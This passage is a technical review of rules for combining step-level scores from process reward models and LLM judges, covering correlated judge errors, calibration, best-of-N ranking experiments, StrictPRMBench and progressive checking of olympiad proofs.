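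Clustering also weakens the "at least $k$ failures" rule. At 100 steps, requiring three failures instead of one cuts the false-fail rate from 63% to 8% under independence, but only from 19% to 10% in the mixture. No small $k$ brings the mixture's rate much below 10%, because a difficult trajectory rarely has just one or two false alarms.

The correlation between false alarms on two steps of a trajectory in this mixture is only 0.074, close to the 0.063 that Zhu measured for a different kind of error. Even this small correlation removes more than two thirds of the false fails here, but it doesn't determine the false-fail rate by itself. With the same average false-alarm rate and the same correlation, rates that follow a smooth (beta) distribution give 24% false fails, while a judge that flags every step in about one sound trajectory in 1,350, and has a 0.93% false-alarm rate in the rest, gives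 61%. To predict the false-fail rate of a real system, a tester needs whole sound trajectories of the relevant length, not just a per-step rate and a correlation.

The arithmetic mean suffers from clustering too. If the errors in any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the noise in the mean is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}},$$

which levels off near $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$ instead of shrinking towards zero. The effect of a single fault still shrinks as $1/T$. In the earlier example of the mean rule with one faulty step, a correlation of 0.063 lowers the AUROC at 100 steps from 0.69 to 0.57.

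### Repeated checks with a shared blind spot

Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of checking the same step again. Suppose a judge misses 30% of faults on any one check, and the system rejects if any check finds a fault. If the misses are independent, three checks leave 2.7% of faults undetected. Now suppose the judge can never detect 20% of faults and independently misses 12.5% of the others on each check. One check still misses 30% of faults, but three checks leave 20.2% undetected, and a hundred would leave 20%.

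Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each faulty answer its own chance of fooling the judge. The faulty answers that pass the first few checks are mostly those with a high chance of fooling it, so each further check adds less evidence than the one before. In one example, half of the answers are correct, the judge never rejects a correct answer, it accepts a faulty one 30% of the time on average, and two checks of the same faulty answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 99.8% of accepted answers would be correct if the checks were independent, compared with 95.3% under the correlated model. After ten, the figures are 99.9994% and 98.2%.

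More checks can make accepted answers less likely to be correct. When Han also lets the judge reject correct answers, with an average acceptance rate of 67%, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, faults that almost always pass are more common than correct answers that almost always pass, so the later checks mainly remove correct answers. Han's results come from theory and simulated data.

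A high miss rate can have causes other than blind spots. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that a strong model's errors can be so subtle that a weaker judge misses them even if it is unrelated to the model. In that case, a more capable judge might help, but switching to a different model family wouldn't help much.

How much a rerun helps depends on how much of the error is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on the same questions and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to run-to-run noise, which averaging can reduce. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the standard deviation between two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 0.095, compared with 1.439 between five different judges, so rerunning a judge that consistent mostly repeats its mistakes.

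Different judges share errors as well. Researchers often summarise a panel of $k$ judges by an effective number of votes,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges with that correlation join the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, and so about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

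In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of two copies of a smaller judge that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36–0.39. Changing the prompt for the same model also does little to reduce shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 combinations of model and prompt, whose errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

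The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it shouldn't replace $T$ in the any-failure formula. For the mixture above, 100 steps have an effective number of about 12. Putting 12 into $1-(1-a)^T$ gives 11% false fails, well below the true 19%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote either. They also found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

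### Three meanings of a step score

Even a judge with no shared errors can give misleading verdicts if the combining rule doesn't fit what its scores estimate. A score of 0.8 on step $t$ could be an estimate of any of these probabilities:

- $c_t$, the probability that step $t$ is correct, given that all earlier steps are
- $p_t$, the probability that steps 1 to $t$ are all correct
- $v_t$, the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues from step $t$

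The table shows the results of applying three rules to each kind of score. In the first two rows, every step has a 0.9 chance of being correct if all the steps before it are correct.

| What the score estimates | Scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_t$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| $p_t$ | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.531 | 0.729 |
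| $v_t$ | 0.60, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.114 | 0.95 |

**Step correctness calls for the product.** By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T.$$

Multiplying the $c_t$ doesn't require faults to be independent, because each $c_t$ already takes the earlier steps into account. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by the probability that it contains no error, given the question and the text so far, and multiplies these probabilities. Its labelled solutions end at the first error, so every labelled step follows only sound steps.

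The scores of steps after an error have no clear meaning under this definition, although the product still includes them. A later step can also expose an earlier mistake. If step 8 contradicts step 3, a judge that scored step 3 before reading step 8 couldn't use the contradiction, so the product of its scores may be too high.

**Prefix correctness calls for the last score.** Since $p_t = c_1 \cdots c_t$, the last score is already the probability that the whole trajectory is correct. It is also the minimum, because the chance that everything so far is correct can't rise when a step is added. Multiplying the prefix scores counts early steps repeatedly:

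$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = c_1^{T}\, c_2^{T-1} \cdots c_T.$$

With 20 independent steps that are each 99% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.82, but the product of the prefix scores is 0.12.

A real judge's prefix scores can rise, either because of noise or because later text confirms a doubtful step. In the second case, the last score can reflect the confirmation, but the minimum is still limited by the low score given before it.

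An unclear prompt can mix the two meanings. Suppose step 3 says 7 × 8 = 54, and step 4 correctly doubles 54 to get 108. If asked whether step 4 is correct, one judge may approve the doubling and another may reject the result. The any-failure rule gives the same verdict either way, provided the judge catches the error in step 3, but the arithmetic mean changes. If every step after an error counts as wrong, a ten-step solution with its first error at step 3 has a mean of 0.2, and one with its first error at step 10 has a mean of 0.9.

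**The last score is also the one to use when step scores forecast the final answer, but for a different reason.** *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of score as the chance that a particular language model, continuing from the text so far, reaches a correct answer. A low score may mean that the problem is hard or the model is weak, even if every step so far is correct.

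If the forecasts are accurate, $v_t$ is the average of the values that $v_{t+1}$ could take. Later forecasts contain everything that earlier ones did and more. Let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$E\big[(Y-v_t)^2\big] - E\big[(Y-v_T)^2\big] = E\big[(v_T-v_t)^2\big] \ge 0,$$

so the last forecast has the smallest expected squared error. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* recommends it for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels (step labels based on how often continuations from that step reach the right answer), and its best-of-N tests agreed.

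The minimum penalises a solution for a temporary drop in its chance of success. In the last row of the table, that chance fell to 0.20 when the model took a wrong turn, then rose to 0.95 when it found a way to the answer. A second attempt with forecasts of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 is less likely to be right, but both the minimum and the product rank it higher. But if the task is a proof and the drop came from an actual error, even an accurate last forecast can lead to a false pass, because it estimates only whether the answer will be right.

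Monte Carlo labels don't always produce a forecast of this kind. For one set of labels, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* ran eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. A PRM that fits these labels perfectly estimates $1-(1-v_t)^8$. If one continuation in ten succeeds from a step, this estimate is 0.57.

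### Calibration

The product is a probability only if the step scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the steps that score 0.9 are correct. Small errors in one direction compound. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct given sound earlier steps, the trajectory has a 37% chance of being entirely correct. A judge that scores every step 0.98 gives a product of 13%, and one that scores every step 0.995 gives 61%. With ten steps, the true chance is 90% and the two judges give 82% and 95%. The effect of a constant bias on the sum of the log scores grows as $T$, while random errors partly cancel, so their effect grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ if they are independent.

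Calibration over all steps isn't enough either, because each score must be right *given that the earlier steps are sound*. Suppose the rates in the earlier mixture describe real faults instead of false alarms, so that steps are wrong 0.1% of the time in 90% of trajectories and 9.1% of the time in the rest. A judge that gives every step 0.99 is calibrated on average. The product of its scores over 100 steps is 37%, but 81% of the trajectories are entirely correct. After a long run of sound steps, the trajectory very probably belongs to the group with the lower error rate, so the next step should score about 0.999.

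Park and colleagues point out that ranking doesn't need calibration, since a transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves the ranking. This is true when each candidate has a single score, and also when step scores are combined by taking the minimum or the last step, but not when they are multiplied. For example, if the true step values are 0.50 and 0.90 for one solution and 0.70 and 0.70 for another, the second has the higher product, 0.49 against 0.45. If a judge scores 0.70 as 0.65 and 0.90 as 0.95 but leaves 0.50 unchanged, the step scores keep their order, but the first solution now has the higher product, 0.475 against 0.42.

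A judge can separate sound steps from faulty ones very well and still be too poorly calibrated for its scores to be multiplied. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that answered whether each step was correct had an AUROC of 0.972. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual share of correct steps, was 0.073, and fitting a correction on 100 labels reduced it to 0.011. If every score were 0.073 too high, ten steps with a true value of 0.90 each would have a product of 76% instead of 35%. If every score were 0.011 too high, the product would be 39%, which is tolerable. Over 100 steps with a true value of 0.98 each, however, even the smaller error would raise the product from 13% to 40%.

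Most recent work on PRM calibration concerns forecasts of whether the final answer will be correct. Park and colleagues estimated success rates by running many continuations from each prefix and found that PRM scores were often too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. They retrained the PRM's output layer to predict a range of success rates because standard temperature scaling didn't correct this enough. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also recalibrated PRM scores as success forecasts. This reduced calibration error except where the original PRM was already well calibrated, and the weakest models gained the most. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a version of squared error that counts only scores above the measured success rate, to measure overconfidence separately from underestimates.

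These corrections make a threshold on the last score more trustworthy. They don't justify multiplying the scores, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts of the final answer all forecast the same event. A system that uses the product needs scores calibrated against step-correctness labels from steps with no earlier error.

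## Ranking experiments: which rule picks the best mathematical solution

Best-of-N tests are an easy way to compare combining rules, because a program can check the final answers. Several research groups have run these tests, and they recommend different rules.

### Product against minimum

Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A model finetuned from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and they used the PRM's scores to choose one. Annotators could mark a step as neutral if it was subtly misleading, or if it was valid but a poor suggestion, and the PRM learned to predict this label too. So they tested each rule twice, once counting neutral steps as good and once as bad.

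| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

On 500 problems, the best and worst of these results differ by four problems. The product beats the minimum by three problems in the first row and trails it by two in the second. A plausible reason for the reversal is that counting neutral steps as bad lowers the scores of many harmless steps, and all of those reductions lower the product, while the minimum depends only on the lowest score. But a different set of 500 problems could easily shift the results by this much. Lightman and colleagues called the differences minor and counted neutral steps as good in the rest of their work.

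The choice of judge mattered much more. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM picked a right answer 72.9% of the time and the ORM 63.8%.

### Voting with combined scores

A system can also use combined scores in weighted voting, where it adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the minimum for best-of-N and the product for weighted voting. They trained reward models on the easier levels of MATH and tested them on all levels.

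In a weighted vote, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose three solutions reach answer X, each with five steps scored 0.70, and one solution reaches answer Y with five steps scored 0.95. Best-of-N picks Y whether step scores are combined by minimum or by product. In a weighted vote, the minimum gives X a total of 2.10 and Y only 0.95, so X wins. The product gives X 0.50 and Y 0.77, so Y wins. The minimum is closer to a plain majority vote here, while the product gives more influence to the solutions with the highest scores.

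Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat best-of-N, whereas Lightman and colleagues had seen no noticeable gain from it. Sun and colleagues suggest that their reward model was less reliable because they trained a weaker base model on difficult problems, so the highest-scoring solution was more often wrong. If so, the best way to use a combined score depends on how reliable the top of the ranking is.

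They trained their preferred judge on both step labels and final-answer labels, so it scores the intermediate steps for correctness and the final step for the correctness of the whole solution. Under the minimum rule, a solution therefore needs high scores on every step and on the answer, while using only the last score would discard the step judgments. With human step labels, this judge outperformed both a PRM and an ORM. With Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose Monte Carlo labels already come from final answers, the extra final-answer training brought no significant improvement.

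Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that the last step's score worked best of the rules they tried. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to generate solutions to the same 500 MATH problems. They first trained a PRM on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected that labels for GPT-4's solutions didn't transfer well to PaLM 2's. So they trained a new PRM on Monte Carlo labels from their own model and used it for weighted voting.

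With the last-step rule, their PRM consistently beat an ORM, so training on step labels can help even when the rule ignores every step score except the last.

The last-step rule has an obvious weakness, because the final step alone determines a solution's score. When Snell and colleagues used the PRM to guide a search for solutions step by step, some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The PRM had helped choose every step in these searches, so the last-step rule was probably not the only cause.

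### Matching the rule to the labels

By 2024, Lightman and colleagues had found a narrow advantage for the product, and Snell and colleagues had found a clearer one for the last step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, traced the disagreement to the training labels. It recommends the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, which predict whether the final answer will be correct, and the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on step judgments from people or judge models. This fits both earlier results, since Lightman and colleagues used human labels and Snell and colleagues used Monte Carlo labels.

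The Qwen team then tested the three rules on PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. Two models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, each generated eight solutions per problem for seven English-language benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with each benchmark weighted equally. The last two PRMs were trained only on labels where Monte Carlo estimates and a judge model agreed.

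| PRM | Labels | 7B: last | 7B: min. | 7B: product | 72B: last | 72B: min. | 72B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
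| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Both agree | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Both agree | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.7 |

The advice for human and judge labels holds up well. In the last three rows, using the last score is the worst of the three rules in five of six comparisons and ties with the product in the sixth.

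The results give much less support to the advice for Monte Carlo labels. The paper describes the last score as significantly better across multiple PRMs trained on such labels. But in the first four rows, it has the highest average in only one of eight comparisons, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd with the smaller generator. It also came first for two PRMs from the company Skywork, which are not in the table, but again only with the smaller generator. With the larger generator, the product came first for all six of these PRMs, though by no more than 0.2 points for the two trained on Math-Shepherd labels.

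Much of this comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, which consists of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The last score often does badly there. With RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and the larger generator, it picked a right answer for 67.1% of these questions, against 83.4% for the product. On the other six benchmarks, the last score averaged 66.5% and the product 67.0%. Without MMLU STEM, the last score ranks first for three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs with the smaller generator and two of the four with the larger one, while the minimum ranks first for the PRM with human labels with either generator. These rankings are closer to the Qwen team's account, but dropping a benchmark after seeing the results is a weak test. It is also unclear why the last score does badly on MMLU STEM. The final step of a multiple-choice solution may do little more than name an option, which would give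 the PRM little to judge.

The team's results on Chinese benchmarks are also mixed. Ranking solutions by their last score worked best in one of the eight comparisons that used Monte Carlo PRMs. It also worked best with the PRM trained on human labels when the larger generator wrote the solutions, reaching 83.3% against 82.4% for the product.

Two other PRMs, the EurusPRM models, don't fit the account. The minimum was the best rule for both, with both generators and in both languages, even though their step scores derive from a model trained only on labels for whole responses, which might seem to favour the last score. In one English comparison, the minimum beat the last score by 4.1 points.

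The type of label therefore gives a reasonable first guess at which rule will work best, but testing the rules on solutions with known answers is a much better way to choose. The argument for using the last score also depends on accurate forecasts, which PRMs often don't give.

### How much the rule matters

Changing the rule would rarely make up for a weak judge. With the smaller generator, taking the most common answer among the eight solutions was right 66.2% of the time. Only the Qwen team's two PRMs with agreed labels reached that figure under any of the three rules. For nine of the eleven PRMs tested with that generator, the best and worst rules were less than two points apart, while the best and worst PRMs were 7.7 points apart under the product rule.

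In one comparison, the choice of rule determined whether the model beat majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.6% with the product, better than the vote, and 66.1% with the last score, very slightly worse than the vote.

The minimum and last-score rules also give the same score whenever a solution's lowest score falls on its final step. The Qwen team found that this happened in more than 40% of responses for four of the PRMs, and interpreted it as a sign that these PRMs had drifted from judging the reasoning towards judging the answer. For such PRMs, comparing the two rules partly means comparing identical scores.

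The paper uses the arithmetic mean only when testing general models as judges. Each judge marked every step as correct or incorrect, and the system picked the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct. With the smaller generator, two judges reached 65.3% and 65.5%, slightly below majority voting. The same judges reached 67.6% and 66.6% when they compared whole solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament. With the larger generator, the tournament improved one judge's result but lowered the other's.

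These results are only weak evidence against the mean itself. If every step of two solutions passes, both solutions score 1 under the mean, the minimum and the product. The judge's marks were too coarse for any of these rules to separate such solutions. The mean can be competitive when PRMs supply graded scores. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, it slightly outscored the minimum.

### What a right final answer hides

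All these tests count a choice as correct if the final answer is correct. The Qwen team checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that many had flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems. A PRM that gives such a solution a low score because of the flaw may do worse on these tests.

The team trained two PRMs for comparison, one with Monte Carlo labels and one with human labels, and the one that was better at picking answers was worse at finding errors. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9% at best-of-N, against 64.9% for the one with human labels. On ProcessBench, a test in which a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels had an average F1 score of 40.1, against 56.5 for the one with human labels. F1 here is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions.

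The same bias could affect comparisons between rules. If a judge finds an error in a solution that still reaches the right answer, the minimum and the product fall, but the last score may stay high. A best-of-N test gives full credit for choosing this solution.

With the smaller generator, an average of 25% of the problems had no right answer among the eight solutions, but best-of-N still picked a solution for each. Best-of-N accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many faulty solutions would pass a given threshold or how many sound ones would fail.

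These tests also barely vary solution length. One generator writes all the candidates for a problem, so their lengths probably differ much less than those of trajectories from different tasks. The small gaps between rules in best-of-N are thus weak evidence about how much the choice of rule matters in a system that must apply one standard to both 10-step and 100-step trajectories.

### Deleting a step on purpose

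StrictPRMBench, a benchmark by the independent researcher Zheng, deliberately varies solution length. It starts with a fixed pool of 32 solutions per problem, written by QwQ-32B-Preview. The problems come from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of simpler word problems. Seven reward models score the steps. The test then copies one solution and deletes a step that the argument needs, leaving the final answer unchanged. The reward model scores the shortened copy from scratch. The copy then replaces another candidate, and the original stays in the pool. Zheng counts a flip if a rule now selects a different solution.

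The earlier deletion example illustrates why the product should flip more often. The deletion raised the product from 0.454 to 0.648 and the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.865. A rival solution with four steps, each scored 0.87, has a product of 0.573 and a geometric mean of 0.870, so it beats the original under both rules. After the deletion, the damaged copy beats the rival under the product but still loses under the geometric mean.

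The reward model would have to lower each of the three remaining scores by about 11% on the shortened copy to cancel the product's gain in this example. Real reward models differ in whether they lower scores that much. The table shows how often the selection flipped.

| Reward model | GSM8K: product | GSM8K: geometric mean | MATH: product | MATH: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6% | 5.8% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
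| InternLM2-7B | 15.6% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2% | 3.9% | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Skywork-7B | 24.1% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0% | 11.6% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

The product flipped more often in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). Eleven of the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for 14 tests. The interval covers only uncertainty about the questions, so it doesn't extend to other reward models or other kinds of edit. The two InternLM2 models are general reward models that Zheng adapted to score steps, and one of them produced the largest gap.

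The inserted copy sometimes replaced the solution that a rule had originally chosen, which could cause a flip simply because that solution was no longer available. Zheng excluded those cases, leaving 4,459 of the 4,622 records. The average difference was nearly unchanged at 9.9 points, and in every remaining flip the rule had switched to the shortened copy.

For the Qwen PRM, the effect is small enough to be in doubt. With the same exclusions, the product flipped on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems and the geometric mean on 7. On MATH, the counts were 17 and 11 of 302. Exact tests gave p-values of 0.0625 and 0.0703, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. This matters because Qwen's documentation uses the product, and the PRM was among the strongest in the best-of-N comparisons above.

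The product also flipped more often than the minimum, by 10.1 points on average, and more often than the last score, by 12.7. But a rule that flips less often when steps are deleted is not necessarily better. Deleting an earlier step changes the last score only if the reward model then scores the last step differently, so a last-step rule can be stable because it is insensitive to missing reasoning. The design may also favour the minimum and last-score rules, because the benchmark used one or the other, depending on the reward model, to choose which solution to edit.

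Reward models do seem to detect some missing steps. In a separate comparison, Zheng deleted either a necessary step or an unnecessary one, such as a restatement. For every reward model on both benchmarks, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting an unnecessary one. The two kinds of deletion came from different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

None of this shows that the geometric mean picks more right answers. On 500 unedited GSM8K pools, the Qwen PRM chose a right answer 447 times with either the product or the geometric mean. On 500 MATH pools, it did so 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from 0.8 percentage points in favour of the geometric mean to 2.0 in favour of the product. The two rules chose different solutions for 216 of the MATH problems. In 149 of those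 cases both solutions had the right answer, so checking final answers can't show which was better reasoned.

When human readers compared solutions that the rules picked from unedited pools, the majority had no preference in 374 of 420 comparisons. Preferences were more common in 200 cases selected because the deletion had made the product and the geometric mean choose different solutions. A majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 of these cases and the product's in one, with no preference in 84 and no majority in two. Zheng warns that the solutions in this second set differ in length by construction, which may have influenced the readers.

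*CoLD* (2025), which Zheng cites as related work, aims to remove length bias from the PRM itself rather than change the rule.

StrictPRMBench has a single author, Zheng, and its current version withdraws or narrows several earlier claims. Zheng no longer relies on an analysis with eight candidates and 20 random seeds, because the detailed records are missing. A claimed 600-question experiment with a larger Qwen PRM now has only 143 usable GSM8K questions, and its result is inconclusive, with 13 flips for the product and 8 for the geometric mean. Zheng also dropped a replication attributed to three experts after an audit found that their completed workbooks were byte-for-byte identical.

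Anyone can recount the main flips from the stored records, but a recount doesn't check the scoring that produced them. The step scores for the edited solutions in the main experiment are also missing, so trying a new combining rule on the same test requires running the reward models again.

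## Accept-or-reject experiments: proofs and reasoning of different lengths

Experiments in which a judge accepts or rejects each solution measure false passes and false fails directly, unlike best-of-N tests. Their results depend heavily on whether "sound" means that every step is correct or only that the final answer is correct.

### Three ways to look for one flaw

Huang and colleagues tested three variants of the any-failure rule on mathematical proofs:

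- Simple: the judge reads the whole proof *n* times.
- Vertical: the system cuts the proof into chunks of at most *k* lines, and the judge checks each chunk once.
- Progressive: the judge reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to *n* rounds. The system drops a proof as soon as a round finds a flaw.

The judge receives the problem and the full proof along with each chunk, but it must report only flaws in that chunk.

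Only the vertical variant adds checks without limit as proofs get longer. With chunks of six lines, a 30-line proof gets five checks and a 120-line proof gets 20, so the longer proof, if sound, has four times as many chances of a false alarm. The progressive variant runs at most $2^n-1$ checks in $n$ rounds, or seven in three rounds. Short proofs get fewer because the pieces have a minimum size.

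The main test set, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems. Huang and colleagues counted a solution as sound only if it earned all seven points. The table compares a single check by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the progressive variant, which ran for up to three rounds with a minimum piece size of six lines.

| | Single check | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
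| Sound proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Faulty proofs caught | about 66% | 81.6% |
| False-fail rate | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| False-pass rate | about 34% | 18.4% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.768 | 0.833 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two rows. The 66% follows from the other two figures for the single check.

Compared with a single check, the progressive variant cut the false-pass rate by about 15 percentage points and raised the false-fail rate by about 7. If both kinds of error count equally, it does better overall only when more than about 30% of the proofs are faulty.

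With the progressive variant, acceptance is also stronger evidence that a proof is sound, while rejection is weaker evidence that it is faulty. A sound proof is 2.7 times as likely as a faulty one to pass a single check, and 4.6 times as likely to pass the progressive variant. A faulty proof is 8 times as likely as a sound one to fail a single check, but only 5.4 times as likely to fail the progressive variant.

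Some of the false passes may come from the grading standard. A proof that earned six of the seven points counts as faulty, but under its prompt, the judge should accept proofs with only minor, easily fixed problems.

The models that Huang and colleagues tested differed little in the share of sound proofs they accepted but a lot in the share of faulty proofs they caught. Weaker models gained more from the progressive variant and also rejected more sound proofs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, balanced F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.79.

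With GPT-5-mini, reading the whole proof twelve times gave a slightly higher balanced F1 than the progressive variant, 0.87 against 0.85. But it took twelve times as much computation as a single check, while the progressive variant took only 2.4 times as much. The progressive variant saves computation partly by dropping proofs with obvious errors after the first round.

Huang and colleagues also used the verdicts to guide revision. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them when a check found a flaw. Its proofs scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round, and 22 with the progressive variant. Six problems are too few to rank the two methods, and on one problem the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking. On a second set of problems, the workflow sometimes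 changed a correct solution into a wrong one. A false fail in such a loop can therefore damage correct work as well as waste a round of checking.

### Why majority voting does little

In a preliminary test by Huang and colleagues, majority voting, which rejects a proof if more than half of the checks find a flaw, had almost no effect on performance. Performance under the any-failure rule improved steadily as they added checks. They explain that most checks miss a subtle error, so the majority accepts the flawed proof.

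*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves the general result for independent votes. Let $g_N(p)$ be the chance that a majority of $N$ checks gives a certain verdict when each check gives it with probability $p$. Going from $2m+1$ checks to $2m+3$ changes that chance by

$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\,p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1).$$

Adding independent checks to a majority vote makes it more likely to catch a flaw when the judge's chance $p$ of noticing that flaw is above one half, and less likely when $p$ is below one half. If the judge notices a flaw 30% of the time, a majority of seven independent checks catches it 13% of the time, while the any-failure rule catches it 92% of the time.

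*Odds Law* (2026) compares voting with requiring every check to accept, under the same independence assumption. Voting needs each vote to be right more than half of the time. The second method needs only a judge that accepts sound work more often than faulty work, because each acceptance then raises the odds that the work is sound.

The flat result for voting fits a mixture of obvious and subtle flaws better than it fits flaws that are all equally easy to catch. If each check had a 66% chance of catching the flaw in every faulty proof, a majority of seven independent checks would catch 82% of them, a visible gain. Suppose instead that a check catches the flaw 95% of the time in 60% of faulty proofs, and 22.5% of the time in the rest. A single check then catches 66% overall, a majority of seven catches 62%, and the any-failure rule catches 93%. Voting makes the judge more likely to catch the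 obvious flaws and more likely to miss the subtle ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

### Whether the false fails are false

Huang and colleagues looked at proofs that the graders had marked as sound but the progressive variant had rejected. They sorted the judge's objections into three groups. A critical objection identifies a real error or a gap that is hard to fill. A minor one concerns a typo or an easily fixed slip. An unfounded one comes from the judge's misunderstanding.

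| Judge | Reviewed | Critical | Minor | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Of the 50 objections from the three stronger judges, 42 identified real problems, though 15 of those were minor. Of the 20 objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were unfounded.

The measured false-fail rate of a strong judge therefore overstates the true rate. GPT-5-mini rejected 15 of every 100 proofs labelled sound. If half of those 15 contain a critical error, as in the review, then only 92.5 of the 100 are sound and the judge wrongly rejected 7.5 of them, a false-fail rate of 8.1%. If minor slips also count as faults, the rate is 3.4%. With a sample of only 20, the corrected rate could plausibly lie between 4.5% and 11%, even counting only critical errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the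 correction would be small.

The single check's 8.3% probably also includes some mislabelled proofs, so comparing it with the corrected 8.1% isn't fair. The review is also one-sided because it started from the judge's objections. It could find errors that the graders had missed, but not errors that both the graders and the judge had missed, each of which would add a false pass. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models is well supported. Their claim that the benchmarks underestimate the gain from pessimistic checking is plausible, but testing it would also require regrading accepted proofs.

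Nearly half of the false fails reviewed for GPT-5 were based on minor objections. The prompt told the judge to accept proofs with only minor flaws, so in these cases the model didn't apply the stated standard. The any-failure rule makes this worse, because one overly strict check is enough to reject the proof.

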